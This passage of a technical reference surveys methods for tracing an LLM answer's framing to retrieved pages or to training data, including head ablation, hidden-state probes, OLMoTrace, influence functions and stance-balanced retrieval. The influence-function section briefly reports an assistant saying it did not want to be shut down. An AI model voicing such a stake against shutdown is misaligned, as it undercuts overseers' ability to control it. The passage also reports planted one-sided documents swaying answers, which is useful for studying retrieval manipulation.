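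The feed-forward score is weaker evidence about memory than its name, the Parametric Knowledge Score, suggests. A feed-forward block also processes information that attention has already brought from the page, so it can change the probabilities without recalling anything the model learned in training. Sun and colleagues describe both scores as proxies.

### Heads that read the question, recall and copy

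Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, mapped the heads of three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared cases where the model answered from a passage with a false answer planted in it to cases where it answered correctly with no passage. They used relevance propagation, which works backwards from the answer and gives each head a share of the credit. They scored each head by its average credit with the passage minus its average credit without it. They called the 100 highest-scoring heads "in-context heads" and the 100 lowest "parametric heads".

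Switching off 20 heads in the situation where they should matter lowered Llama's performance by 14 to 64%, depending on the questions and passages. Switching off 100 lowered it by 44 to 69%. Switching off randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. The selected heads also mattered on a second set of questions that the researchers had not used to select them.

Switching off in-context heads also hurt closed-book answers, where there was no passage to use. The explanation seems to be that some of these heads read the question. The researchers therefore split them into "task heads", which process the question, and "retrieval heads", which fetch the answer from the passage. They tested the roles on short biographies:

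| Heads | Test | Average gain over random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Record the heads' output for a question, then insert it while the model reads another biography with no question | 78.75 points |
| Parametric | Record their output for a fact about one person, then insert it into a question about someone else | 30.41 points |
| Retrieval | Hide a poem's title in a biography and increase the heads' attention to it | 83.15 points |

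The model succeeded in these tests if it answered the missing question, gave the first person's details or wrote the poem's title. The parametric heads had the weakest effect, perhaps because feed-forward blocks hold much of the learned information. Kahardipraja and colleagues did not establish how these heads and blocks work together.

They also used the retrieval heads to trace answers to their source. They trained a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from a model's internal activity, to decide whether the first token of an answer came from the passage. Given one answer from a passage and one from memory, the probe would rank them correctly 94 to 98% of the time. The heads' attention also pointed to the right place in the passage 84 to 97% of the time. For a question about where "llama" originates from, the probe classified "Meta", the company that makes the Llama models,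 as coming from the passage and "South America" as coming from memory.

These high scores are for short answers that the model copied word for word. An earlier method counts a head as a retrieval head if, when the model writes a token, the head attends most to that same token in the context. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this can miss heads that help the model paraphrase. Kahardipraja and colleagues' definition also requires the answer's words to appear in the passage, so it might not work for an argument that the assistant took from page A and reworded.

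The choice of heads also depends heavily on the definition. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) compared the top 20 retrieval heads in Llama-3.2-3B with the top 20 "contextual heads", which control the model's overall attention to its context. Only five heads were on both lists.

### Separate signals and shared heads

Jin and colleagues suggested that context heads and memory heads have mutually exclusive roles. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) dispute this in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, because they found that highly influential heads can contribute to the use of both context and memory at once.

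The way researchers select heads may explain part of the disagreement. Jin et al. and Kahardipraja et al. both scored heads by a difference between the two sources. A head that helped with both equally would score near zero and appear on neither list, however important it was. This method would produce two separate lists even if most heads helped with both to some degree.

In *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a probe that can trace any name the researchers mark through the model's layers. They report that largely separate sets of attention heads carry learned information and information from the context. Traces of both remain across the layers when the two sources conflict, and the signal builds up when they agree. The signal's strength determines how much it influences the answer. If this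 also applies to wording, pages that say "driver tax" would have the most effect on a model that already tends to use the word "tax".

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) found that the context can also reduce recall. It studied models that receive names in text or subjects in images. When a name appeared in text, early attention to the context suppressed the feed-forward blocks that would have retrieved learned facts about the named subject. Blocking that attention moved the models strongly towards their learned answers.

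These findings are compatible if reading the context weakens recall early on, while whatever the model does recall stays visible in later layers. A closed-book answer shows what the model recalls without pages, but the pages may change how much it recalls, so the learned framing may not be present at full strength when the model searches.

### The AttriWiki probe

Researchers have also tried to read the source of an answer from hidden states, without first identifying particular heads. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mei and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, and found that activity in the middle layers indicated which source the model had used.

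Brink and colleagues object that such prompts mix two questions: where an answer came from and how the model settled the contradiction. A classifier trained on these prompts might recognize only the second. Most search results don't contradict the model, so a method that works only on contradictions would have limited use. Their dataset, AttriWiki, therefore gives the model one usable source at a time.

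Each example starts with a name in a Wikipedia passage, such as King Henry III in an article about the Battle of Evesham. The test described at the start of this reference shows whether the model can produce the name without the passage. If it can, GPT-4o-mini removes every mention of the name, so the model has to recall it. Otherwise, the name stays in and the model has to read it. GPT-4o-mini removes a different name from these passages so that signs of editing don't reveal which kind of example it is. GPT-4o-mini then adds an unfinished sentence that calls for the original name, and the model completes it. This produced between 24,336 and 27,244 examples for each of three models, with no human labelling.

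The main probe combines the hidden states from all L layers at one token and applies a simple linear formula:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(w^\top \bar{h} + b)$$

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and the weights α_ℓ are positive and add up to 1. The vector w gives a weight to each number in the combined state, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the model recalled the name. Training sets α, w and b together. In all three models, most of the α weight went to the middle layers.

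Brink and colleagues tested the probe on examples from articles it had not seen in training. They measured performance with macro-F1, which is the average of the probe's F1 scores for the two possible sources. The F1 score for a source combines the share of the probe's guesses of that source that are right with the share of that source's examples that the probe finds.

| Model | Last layer only, first token of answer | Layer-weighted, first token of answer | Layer-weighted, last token of name | Small neural network, last token of name |
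|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

Using all the layers helped considerably, but replacing the linear formula with a small neural network added little. The scores at the first token are more striking because the model has only begun to write the name at that point.

A probe is also cheap once somebody has built it. Adding Qwen cost $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini fees, and each model needed at most about ten hours on one graphics processor. But every model needs its own probe, and an updated model may need a new one. The method also requires hidden states, which users of commercial chatbots can't see.

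### What else the probe could be detecting

Brink and colleagues trained two further classifiers on the text of the passages, without the models' hidden states. These scored between 0.65 and 0.68, when guessing would give about 0.5. They did better than chance because the facts a model knows differ from those it doesn't. The passages for recalled names used broad vocabulary about countries and nationalities, while the others more often contained words such as "towns" and "born in".

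Hidden states also contain information about a text's subject, so part of the probe's success could come from recognizing well-known subjects. Its score of 0.92 should therefore be compared with the text-only score of about 0.66 rather than with 0.5, which still leaves a large gap.

Passages with unknown names differ from the rest in two other ways that a probe could exploit. The model doesn't know the fact, and the answer is in the prompt. Further tests, using the layer-weighted probe at the first token, help to separate these explanations:

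| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| SQuAD questions that the model can't answer from memory, with the right passage | Probe correct for 92 to 99.6% |
| WebQuestions, with no passage | Probe correct for 96 to 99.6% |
| Facts the model knows, with an irrelevant passage | 92% classified as learned |
| Unrelated passage that happens to contain the answer's words (Llama only) | Accuracy of 0.724 |
| Facts the model knows, with the right passage | 87.1% classified as coming from the context |

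A probe that only checked whether the prompt had a passage would get every answer right in the first two tests, because every SQuAD answer should come from the passage and every WebQuestions answer from memory. The test with irrelevant passages rules out the possibility that the probe was only doing this, because it would then have classified those answers as coming from the context.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded a learned answer in over 60% of cases when the prompt also contained text, even if it was irrelevant. That result is compatible with the 92% because the two figures measure different things. Cheng and colleagues counted whether the learned answer appeared, and Brink and colleagues counted how the probe classified whatever the model wrote. A model could abandon the right answer and recall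 a wrong one, and the probe would correctly classify that wrong answer as learned.

The probe did much worse when an unrelated passage contained the answer's words. The linear version's accuracy was 0.724, and the small neural network's was 0.541, barely better than guessing. The network seems to have learned to detect whether the answer appears in the prompt, and the linear probe probably does this to some extent too. However, some of the apparent errors might be correct, because Brink and colleagues did not check that the passages were irrelevant, and a model might take the answer from a passage on another subject.

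This weakness could be serious for search results. Page A might contain the phrase "driver tax" in a quotation it rejects, or in a link to another article. If the model used the word "tax" because of its training, the probe might still attribute the word to the page.

The last test in the table has a similar ambiguity. Brink and colleagues take the 87.1% to mean that models usually use the passage when either source would give the answer. The result does show that the probe isn't simply detecting whether the model knows a fact, but a probe that detected whether the answer was in the prompt would give the same result. Their interpretation gets some support from the false-number test by Abbas and colleagues, which didn't use a probe. Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the passages in that test too, even when it could have answered from memory, so models of this size may well rely mostly on the passages.

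Brink and colleagues also compared their probe with that of Tighidet and colleagues on prompts that contradicted learned facts. Their own probe had never seen such prompts in training, but it scored higher on all three models:

| Model | Probe trained on contradictions | AttriWiki probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.745 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.640 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.757 | 0.793 |

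These scores were well below those on Wikipedia passages, and they varied by subject. For Qwen, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.886 on facts about media but 0.633 on facts about companies, where the older probe scored 0.762. The AttriWiki probe's training examples contained almost no facts about which company owns a product. Someone using a probe on answers about transport policy would therefore need to test it on that subject first.

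An answer can be wrong even when its source is correctly identified. Errors were up to about 70% more common when the model needed a fact from memory but the probe indicated that it had used an irrelevant passage, and about 30% more common when it needed the passage but used its memory. Many other errors occurred when the model had used the right source.

### Names and frames

Jin and colleagues tested facts such as capitals, Kahardipraja and colleagues tested factual answers and biographical details, and Brink and colleagues tested names. None of these experiments tested framing. Brink and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and put one passage in each prompt, so their results may also not carry over to a much larger assistant that combines five pages.

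A bigger problem is that the AttriWiki method needs names that a model can't produce from training alone. If a model can't produce "King Henry III" without the passage, the name must have come from the passage. But every capable model learned the words "tax" and "charge" in training, along with arguments for and against congestion pricing. A model that uses "driver tax" after the phrase is removed from the pages must be drawing on training, but when the phrase is left in, it could have come from either source.

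It is also unclear where in the answer to look for a frame. The cost-to-drivers frame consists of a word, an order of facts and perhaps an omission, so it has no last token to examine the way a name does. Both versions of the congestion answer begin with "Congestion pricing", so the first token is the same for either frame, even though the model may already have begun to favor one side. Brink and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly on natural text with no clear name to examine, and they suggest combining readings from a whole passage.

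Some researchers have begun to study more than single-name answers. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) separates learned and contextual information over several steps of generation instead of at one word. Churchwell, Hermon and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, study conflicts between these two sources of information when models write code. Code is a little closer to framing than the name of a capital city is, because there can be several valid ways to write the same thing.

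An investigator with an open model could use the four-condition comparison to label examples for a framing probe, which would require a few hundred policy topics. On some topics, a frame would be very rare in closed-book answers but common in answers based on slanted pages, so nearly all the framed answers written with those pages would count as source-induced. On other topics, the frame would be just as common without pages. For the learned examples, the investigator would use framed answers written with pages that don't contain the frame, so that the probe couldn't tell the two groups apart just by detecting whether pages were present.

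The tests of the AttriWiki probe suggest three checks for such a probe. It should work on topics that were not in its training examples, do much better than a classifier that sees only the text, and still classify a learned frame correctly when one of the pages contains the phrase "driver tax" for an unrelated reason. A probe that passed all three would be useful for screening many answers, but each label would still rest on rates from groups of answers and could be wrong for any one answer.

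### From a readable signal to a cause

A probe shows that a hidden state contains information about where an answer came from, but not that the model uses that information. For example, a model might keep a record of which words appear in its prompt, and a probe could learn to read that record. If the model's choice between "tax" and "charge" depended on something else, erasing the record would stop the probe from working but leave the answer unchanged.

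To show a cause, an investigator has to change the internal activity and see whether the framing changes. Path patching can do this for the congestion example. The investigator prepares two versions of the five pages, one with "driver tax" on pages A and B and one with "congestion charge" in its place, and makes sure that the two prompts have the same number of tokens. Suppose the probability of "tax" after "Congestion pricing is in effect a" is 0.60 with the original pages and 0.10 with the edited ones. The investigator then runs the original prompt but replaces the output of 20 suspected context heads with their output from the edited prompt. If the probability falls to 0.20, those heads account for

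$$\frac{0.60 - 0.20}{0.60 - 0.10} = 80\%$$

of the effect of the wording. Doing the same with 20 heads chosen at random should leave the probability near 0.60. Otherwise, the change may only show that interfering with any 20 heads disrupts the model.

The opposite swap, which puts the heads' original output into a run on the edited pages, tests whether those heads can produce the word on their own. Kahardipraja and colleagues used both kinds of test. They switched heads off, which showed that the model needed them, and inserted the heads' output into runs on other prompts, which showed what the heads could produce without the original one. Since the model could replace "tax" with "burden", the investigator should also use the coding rule to count the frame in full answers generated with the heads changed.

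An investigator can test a probe in a similar way by shifting the hidden states along its weight vector w, towards "learned" or "from the context". If the model uses what the probe has found, the shift should change which source the answer follows, while a random shift of the same size should not. Brink and colleagues mention other researchers who steer models this way, but they did not run this test on their own probe. A successful test would show that the direction influences the choice of source in general, but not whether a particular word came from page A.

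A negative result is harder to interpret, because several heads can have the same effect. If one head copies "tax" from page A and another copies it from page B, switching off only one of them may change nothing, just as removing only one of the pages may change nothing. The investigator would have to switch off groups of heads, and larger groups are more likely to include heads that the model needs to process the question.

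## Tracing a statement to the training data

Ruling out the search results as the cause of a frame does not show which training text it came from, or that any single text was responsible. If the result of the four-condition comparison is "learned", the frame may have come from thousands of newspaper columns, from one leaflet that many sites copied, or from later training on human preferences. The model may also have learned from text that describes fuel duty and parking fees as taxes on drivers, then extended the idea to a fee that seldom appeared in its training data. A hidden system prompt could produce the same result.

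Retraining the model without the suspected texts and finding that the frame becomes rarer would be positive evidence that the frame came from them. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used this method with small models and simpler targets than framing. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection after removing every sentence their filters identified as having a particular property. They counted something as learned from those sentences only if the first model had learned it and the second hadn't.

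This worked well for some points of grammar. Trained on the full collection, the largest model preferred correct uses of words such as "anymore", which need a negation, in 86% of test pairs. When it was trained without sentences containing such uses, its score fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

It worked much less well for facts. A model trained on Wikipedia got 20.5% of 3,221 facts right, or about 660. The researchers then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland", along with many that mentioned only one. A new model trained on the remaining text got 261 of those 660 facts wrong and still got about 60% right. It also got roughly 160 facts right that the first model had missed, which suggests that some of the 261 losses were due to chance or side effects of the removal. If a model can still name a capital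 city after the sentences that state it are removed, a frame that many writers express in different words will be at least as hard to trace to a particular text.

Nobody outside an AI company can retrain a large assistant with one page removed from its training data, and even for the company, doing this for every page suspected of being a statement's source would be far too expensive. The methods below are cheaper substitutes.

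### Exact matching with OLMoTrace

The most direct substitute is to search the training data for the answer's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a public tool that does this for the OLMo models. The Allen Institute for AI develops these models and publishes all their training data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

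The tool is fast because it relies on an index called a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match for text beginning "a tax on drivers", the software looks up where that text would fit in the list. One of the two neighboring entries must share the longest possible beginning with it, so a single lookup is enough. The whole process has five steps:

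1. Look up the text that starts at each token of the answer and record the longest match. Discard matches that lie inside longer ones, and don't let a match run past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most unusual matches. The software multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and keeps the phrases with the lowest products. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
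3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each phrase, at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping phrases, and merge extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a keyword-search score that gives more weight to rare words, and highlight the phrases in the answer.

For answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took about 4.5 seconds. GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

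The congestion answer has roughly 60 tokens, so OLMoTrace would keep about three phrases. "A tax on drivers" is short and uses common words, so the second step might well discard it in favor of a longer phrase about buses. If OLMoTrace kept the phrase, the user would see ten of what could be thousands of matching documents.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output, or even as support for it. A match shows that the model could have learned a phrase in training. The lack of a match shows even less, because a model can learn a frame from texts that word it differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with computer code. Renaming the variables broke long matches into short pieces that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

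The method may also find matches only for the text around a decision, even when a reader wants to know why the answer took that side. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to an OLMo model's moral judgements and found 86% of the matched tokens in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would account for some of the gap.

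### Influence functions

Influence functions try to estimate a cause instead of finding a resemblance. They ask how much more or less probable an answer would become if the training data contained one more copy of a given text. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula is

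$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

Here z is the training text, θ is the weights, f is the log-probability of the answer and L is the model's loss on z. The last term describes how the loss on the text changes as each weight changes, which determines how training on the text would move the weights. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction, and its inverse shrinks movements that would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data. The first term describes how the answer's log-probability changes with the weights. A text therefore scores highly if training on it would move the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

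On the scale Grosse and colleagues used, a score of 1 means that an extra copy of a text in the training data multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no text scored above 1 for any of the eight answers they plotted. They concluded that the model had learned each answer from many texts. Still, in a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12 to 52% of the total positive influence.

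The kind of training text with the most influence changed with the size of the model. When an assistant wrote that it didn't want to be shut down, the most influential texts for a model with 810 million parameters merely shared words with that statement, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave. If framing works the same way, the texts behind "a tax on drivers" in a large model might be complaints about parking fines that never mention congestion pricing, and a phrase search would miss them.

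Word order mattered too. A text had significant influence only if the words related to the question came before those related to the answer. "Congestion pricing is a tax on drivers" might therefore influence the example answer, while "The latest tax on drivers is congestion pricing" might have almost no effect on it.

These scores depend on several approximations. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, so Grosse and colleagues instead estimated the effect of a smaller adjustment around the finished model. They also searched only part of the training data and left out the later training on human preferences, which could well affect stance.

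Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) scaled up the search in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the effect of each training text into a list of numbers and stores the list. They used it to search all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters, which took 87 terabytes of storage.

They compared TrackStar with BM25 on about 5,400 facts. For each method, they checked whether the ten top passages included one that stated the fact. They also trained the finished model on each passage for one more step and measured how the probability of the right answer changed:

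| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average change in probability after one more step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that moved the model towards it. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, one influential passage mentioned only that he was born in Amsterdam. This is the distinction between corroborative and contributive attribution, applied to training data. But measuring a passage's effect in an extra step at the end of training doesn't show what originally taught the model the fact. Chang and colleagues note that a model may learn a common fact early, after which further passages about it have little effect.

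Sindlinger and colleagues used their retrained models to check influence scores more strictly. They took facts that the model had learned only when the relevant sentences were present, and examined the ten highest-scoring sentences for each. In the Wikipedia model, under one common version of the method, only 19% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These may have helped by making a name more familiar, but they would be poor evidence that a particular page taught the model a particular claim.

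Other results are mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily change its behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores matched the effects of removing or reweighting data only weakly. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant texts lower the accuracy of attribution, so a slogan repeated on hundreds of sites would probably be harder to trace. But *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) introduces a method that covers style, which is closer to framing, as well as facts, and reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch.

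All these methods need both the weights and the training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also points out the risk that an investigator could keep trying methods until one traces the statement to the text they wanted to find. Choosing the method before seeing any results avoids this.

### NanoKnow

A third approach asks whether the training data contained an answer at all. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used nanochat, a family of small open models trained on a public collection of 97 million educational web pages. They sorted questions from two standard sets in three steps:

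1. Use BM25 to find the 100 pages that best match the question.
2. Keep those that contain the answer's exact words.
3. Show another language model the words around each match and ask whether they answer the question.

The third step removes coincidental matches. For example, one question asked who won a basketball championship, and the words "South Carolina" appeared in a page about a different game. After all three steps, the training data supported 66.2% of one set of questions and 70.9% of the other.

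Without documents, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6% and 11.4% of the supported questions, but 0.8% and 1.5% of the unsupported ones. In the larger models, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that the researchers found in more than 50 pages as for answers they found in one to five.

This is good evidence that having an answer in the training data matters, but it is only a correlation. Common answers may be easier for other reasons, and the sorting doesn't identify which of 50 pages the model learned the answer from. The method requires access to the training data and the ability to question the model, but not access to its weights.

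For the congestion example, an investigator could count how often pages about congestion pricing use each frame. Sorting by exact answer wouldn't work, because any large collection of web text contains both "tax" and "charge". Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did something similar for stance. They sampled the training data of three open model families, had a language model label each political document's position on eight policy issues, and found a correlation of 0.88 between the balance of positions in the data and the models' own positions.

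A correlation that strong makes training data a plausible source of a model's stance. But the collections took very similar stances, so the study can't show that a model trained on text with a different slant would have leaned another way. The study also concerns whole collections, so it couldn't trace the word "tax" to a leaflet.

### When the page was also in the training data

A statement is hardest to trace when page A is in both the search results and the training data. This is probably common, since models are trained on the same open web that they search. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of Uyghur web data. A government's framing could reach an answer through the weights, the search results or both.

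Removing page A from the prompt doesn't remove it from the weights, so the tests described earlier measure only what the retrieved copy adds. If page A had taught the model to write "a tax on drivers", the closed-book rate would be high, and the verdict would be "learned" even though the frame came from page A. To separate the two routes completely, an investigator would need two models, one trained with page A and all its copies and one without them. Suppose these are the rates of the cost-to-drivers frame:

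| Training data | No search | Original pages in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without page A or its copies | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| With them | 0.20 | 0.70 |

In this invented case, putting the pages in the prompt raises the rate by about 0.5 whichever model is used, while including page A in the training data raises it by 0.05 to 0.08. Differences as small as the second could easily be chance, because two training runs on the same data can also produce different models. The investigator would need several training runs with page A and several without it.

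Gu and colleagues tested part of this by giving nanochat passages from its own training data. On one set of questions, the passages raised the 1.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 22.4% to 47.6%, as graded by another model, so they clearly helped even though the model had already been trained on them. On the other set, where the prompt always included a suitable passage, the model correctly answered 73.6% of the questions supported by its training data and 68.8% of the unsupported ones. What it had learned in training may therefore have helped even when the prompt contained the answer, although the unsupported questions may have been harder.

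### Cut-off dates, invented entities and altered details

An investigator without a second model still has three ways to make sure the retrieved page contains something that could not have been in the training data.

**Cut-off dates.** A model can't have learned from a page that appeared after its training data ended. Suppose the assistant's cut-off is January 2026 and page A appeared in August, reporting a 12 per cent fall in traffic from a study published in June. If the answer gives that figure, it almost certainly came from the search results. If the answer also uses the word "tax", that word could have come from training, because people were calling such fees taxes long before January. The cut-off rules out page A as a training source, but not older articles that use the same word.

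The test works better for a new phrase. If a campaign group coined "the $10 gate" in June and the phrase appears in the answer, retrieval is by far the best explanation. The investigator should confirm that the phrase never appears in closed-book answers, although even if it is missing from 40 of them, the model could still use it up to 7% of the time. Dates can also mislead, because a page with a new date may contain old text, and a company may add newer material in the later stages of training.

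Invented subjects like those Chiang and Lee used can also test framing. For the congestion example, an investigator could move the whole story to an invented city, such as Velmora, and check that the name has no other meaning online. Any specific claim the model makes about Velmora's charge must then come from the pages or be made up.

The frame can still come from training, because the model has learned about congestion pricing in general. So the investigator prepares two sets of pages about Velmora, one that says "driver tax" and one that says "congestion charge". Suppose the frame appears in 27 of 40 answers with the first set and 11 of 40 with the second. The "driver tax" wording raised the rate by 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.60, and no training text about Velmora can have contributed. The 11 answers may reflect the learned frame or the facts that both sets share. The result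 also applies only to Velmora. A model might rely more on the pages for an unknown city than for London, which its training data covers extensively.

Altering details in the retrieved pages is the most useful test when page A was in the training data, because it makes the retrieved copy different from the learned one. The investigator changes the charge from $10 to $11.40 throughout the pages, including titles and captions, and replaces "driver tax" with "congestion charge". The new amount should be believable, because a model may reject an absurd one.

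Suppose 36 of 40 answers give the price as $11.40, and 9 of those 36 also call the fee a tax. The price came from the retrieved pages. The word "tax" no longer appears in any of those pages, so if it isn't in the question or the instructions either, it came from the model's training. A single sentence can therefore combine a figure from a page with a framing learned in training, and finding the source of the figure doesn't show where the framing came from.

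Sometimes a website's editors make the change themselves. If page A originally gave the charge as $9 and they later corrected it to $10, an answer that gives $9 may come from an old copy in the training data. An investigator can check for the correction in a web archive without access to the model, even for answers that already exist. But the search tool might also have returned an outdated copy, or another page might repeat the mistake.

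There is little direct evidence for these tests on framing. The closest is NanoKnow's near-zero accuracy on unsupported questions, which supports the assumption behind all three tests that models can seldom produce specific details their training data lacked.

### Models with closed training data

Most commercial assistants have closed training data, so outsiders can't run OLMoTrace, influence functions or NanoKnow on them. Outsiders can still measure how often a frame appears without search and use the three tests to find out what the retrieved pages contributed. Developers can also rule out a hidden system prompt by writing their own.

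Searching public web data for page A and testing whether the model can recite it can't establish which text the model learned the frame from, or whether the frame came from web pages or from later training on human preferences. Finding page A in a public collection of web data shows only that the company could have used it. If the model can recite several paragraphs of page A with search switched off, it has very probably trained on some copy of the page. But that copy may have been on another site, and reciting the page doesn't show that it shaped how the model frames congestion pricing.

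For closed models, the best available approach is to combine several kinds of indirect evidence. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for state-coordinated media in open training data, ran training experiments, and then audited commercial models. The commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers also found that models were more favorable towards governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, which their abstract describes as a correlational result. The training experiments make it more credible that state media caused these differences, because they show the effect when researchers control the training data, and the audits found a matching pattern in commercial models. Together, the experiments and audits support the claim that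 a large body of text can give a model a general leaning, but they could not show that a particular article put a particular word into an answer.

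## Reducing the influence of source framing

Developers can reduce the influence of source framing when software chooses the pages, while the model writes, when it picks each word, and when the reader sees the answer. Users can apply some of these methods themselves.

### Searching for more than one side

For the congestion question, an assistant could search for "congestion pricing traffic reduction", "driver tax cost to commuters" and "congestion pricing evaluation", then take pages from each set of results. This takes little extra work and may turn up facts that a single query would miss.

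Naming the desired side in a search query is less reliable. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested three embedding models on queries such as "Find statements rejecting" followed by a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three overall, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on topic but took the wrong side. Deleting the word that specified the side, such as "rejecting", barely changed the model's similarity scores.

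Training the model to reject arguments for the wrong side cut the error to 2%. On another set of arguments, however, the share that took the requested side but on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. More varied training examples reduced this problem in models that were powerful enough. A standard reranker, a second model that re-sorts search results, undid most of the gain by bringing the error back up to 35.3%.

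An assistant with an ordinary search tool should therefore probably use each side's vocabulary in its queries instead of adding "for" or "against". Sparacino and colleagues measured which arguments the search returned, not what a model wrote from them, so this practice is sensible but untested as a remedy for framing.

A model can also check whether it needs to search again. In *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025), one agent argues that the retrieved pages are sufficient, another argues that they aren't and proposes better queries, and a third judges the debate. If all five pages opposed the fee, the second agent could propose a search for its benefits. However, its instructions cover only whether the pages are sufficient, so a developer would have to add an instruction to check whether they are balanced.

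### Choosing pages by stance

More searches don't help if the five pages that reach the model still support the same side. Yang and colleagues tested a rebalancing method that gives the model two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral. It worked much better than instructing the model to be fair, and its effect on the stance of answers is well supported. It also takes little computing time. Labelling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time Claude typically took to write an answer, and about 16% of that time on an ordinary processor.

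Picking five of the top 20 documents at random barely helped. The stance score was +0.330 after supporting documents and −0.234 after opposing ones, compared with +0.373 and −0.325 for the usual top five. A wider pool is therefore not enough without the stance labels.

The method didn't seem to harm answers when nobody had added one-sided documents. GPT-5.4 rated their coverage of arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the method and 4.0 without it, and its accuracy ratings hardly changed. This test combined rebalancing with the instruction to be fair, so either could explain the improvement.

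At least one of the five chosen documents was mislabelled for 30.5% of questions in the supporting run and 23.3% in the opposing run. Ordinary web pages often argue both ways, which probably makes them harder to label than the model-written documents in this test. If the top 50 results contain too few documents for one side, the software fills the empty places by search rank, so the set can still favour one side.

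A fixed quota also gives both sides equal space. That is reasonable for congestion pricing, but for a medical treatment that doesn't work, it would bring in misleading pages that an ordinary search might have ranked lower. A single misleading document could reverse GPT-4.1's answers in the health experiment described earlier. An assistant should use the quota only for questions on which informed people disagree, and it may misjudge which questions those are.

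### Drafting before searching

A model can also write its answer before it sees any pages, then revise it:

1. Write a closed-book draft and save it.
2. Search, then give the model the draft and the pages.
3. Change the draft only where a page supplies a fact or argument that the draft lacks or gets wrong.
4. Record each change, the page behind it and the reason.

For the congestion question, the record might look like this:

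| Draft | Revision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "usually reduces traffic" | "reduced traffic by 12 per cent in the first year" | Page C reports a measurement |
| Nothing about commuters | "Commuters with no bus or train nearby have to pay" | Page A raises a cost that the draft left out |
| "charge" | "tax" | Pages A and B use the word |

The first two changes add information. The third only copies a word, so a reviewer could reverse it without losing anything.

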